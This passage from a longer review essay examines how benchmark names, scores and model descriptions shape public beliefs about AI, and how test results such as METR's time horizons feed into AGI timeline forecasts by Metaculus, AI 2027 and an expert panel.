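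Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the most capable models can cause the most harmful overconfidence. They scored each belief using *b*, the believed chance of a correct answer. The score is *b* when the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, so a larger *α* gives more weight to doubting wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest possible total. With *α* = 1, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. With *α* = 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, below the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392.

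The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With *α* = 99, the result depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. It implies that people would have given GPT-4 and Alpaca each a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The models differ by only a percentage point or two on this measure, based on 500 sampled pairs. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, and the people whose judgements were used to train BERT did not know which model they were judging.

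Participants in the experiment saw a single answer. A benchmark score summarises hundreds, so it is better evidence of ability, but a headline usually leaves out the questions. Participants could read the questions and use the subject matter to limit their conclusions. Someone who sees only the name "General Science Reasoning Test" has less information and might generalise further, but the experiment didn't test this.

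### Why success on hard questions impresses people

Many benchmark names emphasise how hard the questions are for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied what people conclude from such difficulty. They hypothesised that people expect the same things to be hard for AI as for humans, which they called *human projection*.

The log-odds formula from educational testing shows how this expectation affects beliefs. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be weak (ability *θ* = 0) or strong (*θ* = 2). A strong system solves a hard problem (difficulty *b* = 2) 50% of the time, and a weak one solves it 12% of the time. On an easy problem (*b* = −2), the strong system succeeds 98% of the time and the weak one 88%. The table gives the probability that the system is strong, given one result.

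| Result | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system succeeds | 53% | 81% |
| The system fails | 13% | 36% |

One success on a hard problem seems like strong evidence that a system is capable, as one failure on an easy problem does that it isn't. This reasoning is correct if the problems are as easy or hard for the system as they are for people. If human difficulty is unrelated to the system's chances of success, a result should change beliefs by the same amount whether people find the problem easy or hard.

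Dreyfuss and Raux tested the hypothesis with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 at the time, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. How hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it. They then paid participants for accurate predictions. One group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results, and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person.

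When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants expected a person's chance of success to be 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's to be 3.2 points lower. Human difficulty therefore affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as their predictions for people, although it did not predict ChatGPT's actual results. Participants also revised their beliefs in the directions shown in the table, with larger increases after success on hard problems and larger decreases after failure on easy ones.

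These results plausibly explain why "PhD-level" or "Humanity's Last Exam" might impress readers, but the experiment included no benchmark names. Judging AI as they would a person can also lead people to dismiss it. ChatGPT once miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and someone who treated that like a person's mistake would have badly underestimated its other abilities.

Another of their experiments measured behaviour. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI system, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People succeeded 78% of the time on one set of problems and 23% on the other, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best final decision was to use the AI only for the second set, which gives an average success rate of 72%.

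Among the 59 participants whose AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15% of another 58 participants who saw the same AI presented as a neutral "black box". Giving the AI both sets produced an average of 66%. That was relying on it too much, but using people for everything would have been a much bigger mistake, with an average of about 50%.

A field experiment with about 900 current or expecting parents showed how people can reject a useful system. The parents read real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot, had misunderstood a question. Some saw errors a person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger errors, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally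 useless.

Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more understandable errors, 49% chose the link to Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. The shares who went on to use the chatbot were 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful. A few examples of a system's output can therefore change what people do, at least when the examples are vivid and people choose right after seeing them.

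### Changing the description of a model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing benchmark publicity in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models and a web page introducing a model from the same family. The page listed the model's name, release year and ratings for reasoning, speed and creativity. Two of the ratings came from the model's position on Chatbot Arena's leaderboards. The page described the model they were using for a third of the participants, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest.

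Before using the model, people given the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those given the unflattering one. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less, at 4.21 compared with 3.96 on a five-point scale. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the gap in their impressions was narrower but still there, even though people given the flattering description were, on average, using weaker models.

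The paper's description of the procedure puts the first questionnaire before the web page, but its analysis treats the answers as reactions to the page. If the questionnaire came first, the page could not have caused the initial gap. But a gap in perceived intelligence this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments, so the order in the description is more likely a mistake.

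The description had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they were actually using. However, Morabito and colleagues report that on the acronym task, people who expected a better model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones and stayed closer to the model's wording. The cause is uncertain, because their weaker models may have given them worse suggestions, so they had to try again.

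The experiment is good evidence that publicity affects first impressions, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the scores, because participants who read about GPT-5 saw a famous name, a recent date and high ratings together. The researchers also didn't ask participants about untested abilities or the future of AI.

Two other experiments varied how AI was described, without mentioning benchmarks. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a task when they thought AI was helping them, but two different AI labels raised expectations by similar amounts. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three short videos that explained language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion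 framing changed which mental capacities people thought the models had.

### Telling people that powerful AI is near

Even a direct warning may have little effect on people's wider views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. The texts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date.

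According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job losses, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three texts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change the policies they supported. When the researchers compared each text with the control group, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. They suggest that people may have found the later date more credible.

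A benchmark headline would probably affect views on jobs even less. Menon and Zhang's texts stated outright that AI could replace workers, whereas someone who reads that a model scored 99.9% on a set of puzzle games has to work out what that means for employment.

The experiment gives little reason to think that test scores leave people's expectations about AGI unchanged. People may find a test result harder to dismiss than a prediction because it has already happened. Someone could also read about a high score, decide that AGI will come ten years earlier than they had thought, and still not worry about their own job.

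The survey could also have missed small effects. With four equal groups of 610 people and a yes-or-no question on which opinion was evenly split, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 5.6 percentage points. A single headline might shift opinion by only one or two points, but people see many headlines over several years. A one-off survey can't show whether these changes add up or fade.

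*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that short readings did not significantly change AI specialists' agreement with statements about AI, but the readings were not about benchmarks. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) notes that there is little evidence even on how computer scientists interpret model leaderboards in their daily work.

### The missing experiment on names

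Critics often state the effect on the public as a fact. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, write that many prominent benchmarks "mislead the public into thinking that AI systems become more and more 'human-like'", but offer no data on what the public thinks. Mitchell was more careful, writing that terms such as "reading" and "understanding" "can be misleading to the public" and may unconsciously influence experts as well. Baack and colleagues say that the benchmarks companies highlight are "likely to shape public perception". They cite Nielsen's review and the study by Magalhães and Smit, which both examine newspaper coverage rather than readers' beliefs.

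The experiments on human projection and on model descriptions make the critics' claim plausible, but no published study appears to have randomly varied a benchmark's name while keeping everything else the same.

At least two registered trials are about related beliefs. *Anticipating AI* (2026), registered by Fossett and three other investigators, is about beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. In its registry entry of 10 February 2026, the design is confidential and there are no results. The trial was planned to end on 30 September. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) was due to show people different videos in June and measure their expectations about jobs and incomes.

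Researchers could test the effect of names directly with a fairly simple experiment. Participants would read a short news report about a real AI system's score, say 85%, on a set of grid puzzles. The reports would differ only in whether they called the test "Grid Puzzles B", "Abstract Reasoning Test" or "General Intelligence Test". New names would work better than famous ones such as ARC-AGI, which some participants would already have opinions about.

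Participants would then estimate the chance that the system could do each of several tasks the report didn't mention. Some tasks would be similar to the test, such as a new kind of visual puzzle, and others very different, such as keeping a shop's accounts for a month. Participants would also estimate the probability that AGI, under a stated definition, will exist by 2030, 2035 and 2050. If estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per name would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two names.

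The researchers would need to run the system on the same tasks, because a name that raises people's estimates doesn't necessarily mislead them. Suppose the name "General Intelligence Test" raised the average estimate for the accounts from 40% to 55%. The higher estimate would be less accurate if the system failed at the accounts, but more accurate if it succeeded.

The researchers could also show half of each group three of the puzzles. If the name affected only the people who hadn't seen them, newspapers could prevent the problem by printing an example next to the score. To measure behaviour, they could let participants assign a task to the system or to a person and pay them a bonus if the task was done successfully, much as Dreyfuss and Raux did. Asking the same questions again a month later would show whether any effect of the name had lasted.

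## How test results enter forecasts of when AGI will come

Forecasters state their beliefs as dates and probabilities, so the effect of test results on their beliefs is easier to trace than the effect on newspaper readers' beliefs. Some forecasts concern a milestone whose definition includes a benchmark. Others extend a trend in test results to a chosen level. People also revise a date after reading about a result, using judgement rather than explicit calculation.

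### Milestones defined by benchmarks

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. A single system has to meet four conditions:

1. It passes a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
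3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or talk about the game it is playing. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), forecasters in early 2026 expected a system that meets all these requirements by February 2028.

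That date looks late given the abilities involved. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions. But the Loebner competition last took place in 2019, and developers have little reason to keep SAT exams out of their training data or to spend 100 hours on an Atari game from 1984. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI will be able to do and whether anyone will run the required tests under the required conditions.

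The November 2030 date from July 2026 comes from a harder Metaculus question, about "general AI". To qualify, a system must average 90% on MMLU, score 90% on a set of programming problems, pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and assemble a detailed model car with a robot. *Futures of Intelligence* gives a date of July 2033 for this question, so the forecast moved by almost three years within months. Leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so a new record there can't have caused the change. The forecasters must have changed their minds about the robot, the Turing test or the general speed of progress.

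Including benchmarks in a definition of AGI makes it easier to agree on whether AGI has arrived. But once AI has met a benchmark condition, further results on that benchmark can't directly change the arrival date, which then depends on the harder conditions that remain.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

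P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that it had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a *β* of about 0.81. The curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

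The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon of about two hours doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

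Wijk and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. After the tasks were revised in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. The post cites this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, though it also predicts that growth will slow.

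Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. At a four-month doubling time, that factor equals about five months of progress.

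A constant doubling time also does not prove that AI is improving at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of the leading models were moving through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which could account for some of the acceleration in 2024.

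### From one and a half hours to eight

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon that METR had published was 1.5 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach eight hours, a full working day, is

log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4.

At four months per doubling, this takes about 10 months, which gives a forecast date of February 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 17 months, which gives September 2027.

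The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel considered the same milestone that spring. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, while members of the public said 2037.

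The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. To rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by then, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, as in METR's original trend, but to reach eight hours by the middle of 2030 it would then have to double only every 34 months. The experts' medians imply that progress will become almost five times slower after 2026. Superforecasters' answers imply a doubling time of about 15 months over the same later period.

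The trend gives no reason to expect such a slowdown, though one is possible. Some panellists may have doubted that METR would have tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. Others may have answered the two questions without checking whether their answers were consistent.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a longer 80% horizon, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, which brings the extrapolated dates forward to October 2026 and February 2027.

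*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is METR's usual 50%, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now around seven hours. That would be very close to the milestone that the median expert expected by 2030. The seven-hour figure is rough, partly because most of the human times for the new tasks are also estimates.

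### AI 2027 and the gap to real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic marking. The people timed for comparison were also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. An eight-hour horizon on these tasks therefore would not mean that AI could do a day of anyone's job. Forecasters who want a date for AGI have to estimate how much further AI must progress after mastering such tests.

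*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most famous attempt to turn test results into a forecast. Its forecasters wanted to predict the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming of an AI company's best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. In one of their models, they estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They then added time for AI to meet several demands of real work that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as completing month-long projects, handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

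Listing the gaps makes the argument easier to criticise. But the forecasters had data for the benchmark and relied mostly on their own judgement for the gaps. If the benchmark saturates in one to two years and closing the gaps takes another one to six, almost all the uncertainty comes from the gaps, and a new RE-Bench score can hardly reduce it.

Another of their models extended the time horizon, with some probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for an endless series of doublings is

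4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

After 40 months the horizon is infinite. A critic who writes as titotal objected to this in 2025. The 40 months don't depend on the starting horizon, so models that can do one-second tasks and models that can do one-hour tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. The date depends only on the current doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, not on the measurement that seems to drive the forecast.

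One reason to expect such a curve eventually is that a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so each doubling may require fewer new skills. And if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit. But this argument doesn't show that the figure should be 10%. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an ordinary exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's forecasters, also discusses when horizons become infinite.

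Later results make *AI 2027* look too fast on one measure and too slow on another. A reply to tdo's post pointed out that the scenario's faster-than-exponential line had the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. The real figure was still 1.5 hours the following April. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts AI's contribution to AI research several months ahead of the scenario.

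The AI Futures Project's later model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. This approach still requires a threshold, and the group has considered 80% horizons from about 3 to 125 years of human work. Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would have to double about 11 times to reach the lower threshold and about 16 times to reach the higher one.

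An enormous disagreement about the threshold therefore changes the date by less than two years if the doubling time is four months. Slowing the doubling time from four months to seven delays reaching even the lower threshold by almost three years. The growth rate matters more than the exact threshold, provided that growth stays exponential far beyond any task METR has tested.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between forecast time horizons and those on real work is large and growing. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates 80% horizons on real research tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, and those from *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June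 and October than either forecast implied.

A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. The claim that real-world horizons are growing more slowly is more damaging, because the delay would then get longer every month, but that claim rests on only a few months of data.

Horizons at 80% success can also understate how well AI systems do real work. Suppose a quarter of employees' requests are impossible as written, perhaps because a file is missing. Even a perfect system would then succeed only 75% of the time and have no 80% horizon. Naam's essay includes a reply to this objection. Agents look more capable at lower success rates. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

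Other evidence confirms that a gap exists. METR's November tests included new tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index.

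### The expert panel's forecasts in spring 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel that began in 2025 with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

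| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Eight-hour horizon at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | not reported |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees on AGI before 2100, which experts gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

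The question was also about whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it exists. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics objected to how it had presented answers to a similar question about what panellists would later judge.

The experts' median date for AGI is 20 years later than their median date for an eight-hour horizon. They apparently see a much wider gap between METR's tasks and the whole of office work than the AI Futures Project does. The panel's definition of AGI explains some of the difference, since a single occupation that proved hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI.

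The survey also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 one of the century (such as electricity), level 9 one of the millennium (such as agriculture) and level 10 a change on the scale of the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

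Among people who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Over roughly the same nine months, the longest 80% horizon more than tripled, from 25 minutes to 1.5 hours. Most panellists either had expected such progress or didn't consider it strong evidence about 2040.

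Experts and superforecasters were more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, with 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expecting it to be good. Most experts (72.7%) thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Revising a date by judgement

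Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, lowers the probability that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028. Greenblatt calculated that progress had sped up, with METR's horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had thought a larger jump quite possible, perhaps to a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August, and GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

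In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. By March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Cotra therefore didn't take the 12 hours literally, but still thought the result meant faster progress.

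In the November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

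Expecting the same speed in AI research makes sense only if the two fields are alike in the ways that matter. A computer can quickly check some AI research results, such as whether a program runs faster, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's November results on judgement tasks are a reason to expect slower progress in choosing research directions, though they cover few tasks.

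Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated on Patel's podcast two weeks later, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. The ten-year gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 overstates their disagreement, because matching the best experts in every field is a different milestone from automating all work, which would probably also take robots and a great deal of construction. Erdil's 20% chance of such an explosion within about two years also shows that Erdil does not consider fast progress far-fetched.

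People also revise their AGI forecasts because of evidence they can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. Those readers were mostly relying on METR's judgement, since they could check few of the underlying observations.

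### How the choice of scale changes the picture

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how one improvement can look very different on different scales. They start from *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Suppose *L* is the avoidable part of the loss for each token, and a correct answer needs *T* tokens in a row without a mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

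accuracy = e^(−*LT*).

The table applies this formula to five invented models. Each has half the avoidable loss of the one before.

| Model | Avoidable loss per token | Score on 100-token answers | Answer length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 2% | 17 tokens |
| B | 0.02 | 14% | 35 tokens |
| C | 0.01 | 37% | 69 tokens |
| D | 0.005 | 61% | 139 tokens |
| E | 0.0025 | 78% | 277 tokens |

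The same progress looks different depending on what is plotted. Loss falls by less with each step, so progress seems to be fading. The benchmark score rises faster at first, then slows as it approaches 100%. The length of answer the model can manage grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line.

The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves like the straight line. It estimates a model's ability from many benchmarks with a version of the log-odds formula, on a scale that Epoch AI set so that GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 16 points higher, at 166. Over the same period the 50% time horizon rose roughly 17-fold, from a little over two hours to about a working week, again assuming that the latest figure is for 50% success. Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to about four points on the index, although METR changed its tasks in between.

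Neither scale measures how much more capable Astra is. An index score of 166 doesn't mean 11% more ability than a score of 150, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Hours have a real zero, but if they measured amounts of ability, one minor release would have added more ability than all previous AI progress, since by Cotra's figures the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6.

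Hours are still the right unit for some purposes. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours anyway and only wants fewer errors, so this engineer gains less and less as the success rate approaches 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and benefits from every doubling of that length. Fogelson and colleagues prove that cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones on any measure with a maximum, but that the gap can last forever on a measure without one. A claim that open models are catching up may therefore depend as much on the measure as on the models.

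A forecast depends on whether the horizon is assumed to grow by a constant amount or to double at a constant rate. The longest 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to 90 minutes in April 2026, or by nearly eight minutes a month. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in mid-2030, whereas a constant doubling time gives March 2027. The 2030 date matches the expert panel's median, though the published summary doesn't show that its members reasoned this way. METR found that linear growth fits the historical data badly, which is a good reason to prefer the 2027 date.

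In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which is the loss after a model's first, general stage of training, measured here on OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Growth in the time horizon did not speed up comparably, since the latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as the estimate from January.

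OpenAI had also suggested perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, as a measure for agreed limits on AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes place after pretraining, so it can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its pretraining loss. A company under a perplexity limit could keep improving its models that way, and a forecaster who plots only loss would miss those gains.

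### How the wording of a milestone changes the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will match people. In the survey published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation.

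*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports median survey forecasts of 2047 for AI to be able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation, a difference of 69 years. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, whose report language models drafted under human direction, suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, whichever question they answered. A more likely explanation is that people think of something small and well defined when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation".

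According to Sarma and colleagues, forecast dates for the same milestone shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded. Some survey respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, while others gave the chance of reaching it within a given number of years.

These differences are larger than most of the changes people attribute to new test results. Comparing Metaculus's 2030 with the panel's 2050 means comparing a list of tests with a standard for every office job. Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids this problem. Between the two surveys, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers had come to expect faster progress, but the size of the change still depended on the wording of the question.

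### Forecasters' record on benchmark scores

Nobody can yet check most forecasts of AGI, but several old forecasts of benchmark scores can now be compared with actual results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

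In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included similar questions with deadlines in 2025. The table shows the median probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome by 2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
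| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because they all stem from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Superforecasters are usually cautious about predicting dramatic change, which helps them on most political questions but made their forecasts less accurate here.

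The later forecasts for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were much closer to the actual results. In 2026 forecasters were again too cautious about time horizons. Mythos had nearly reached the expert panel's median forecast for December with almost eight months of the year left.

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores are not necessarily predicting AGI too late, because targeted effort can raise scores faster than the abilities that a job requires. A forecaster could have been wrong about every score in the table and still be right that the remaining gap will take decades to close. But their record does weaken the argument that AGI is far off because experienced forecasters expect slow progress. That expectation was usually wrong on the questions whose answers are now known.

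## How far a test result should move a forecast

When people change their AGI forecast after reading about a test result, they usually choose the size of the change by feel. They can check it with Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability.

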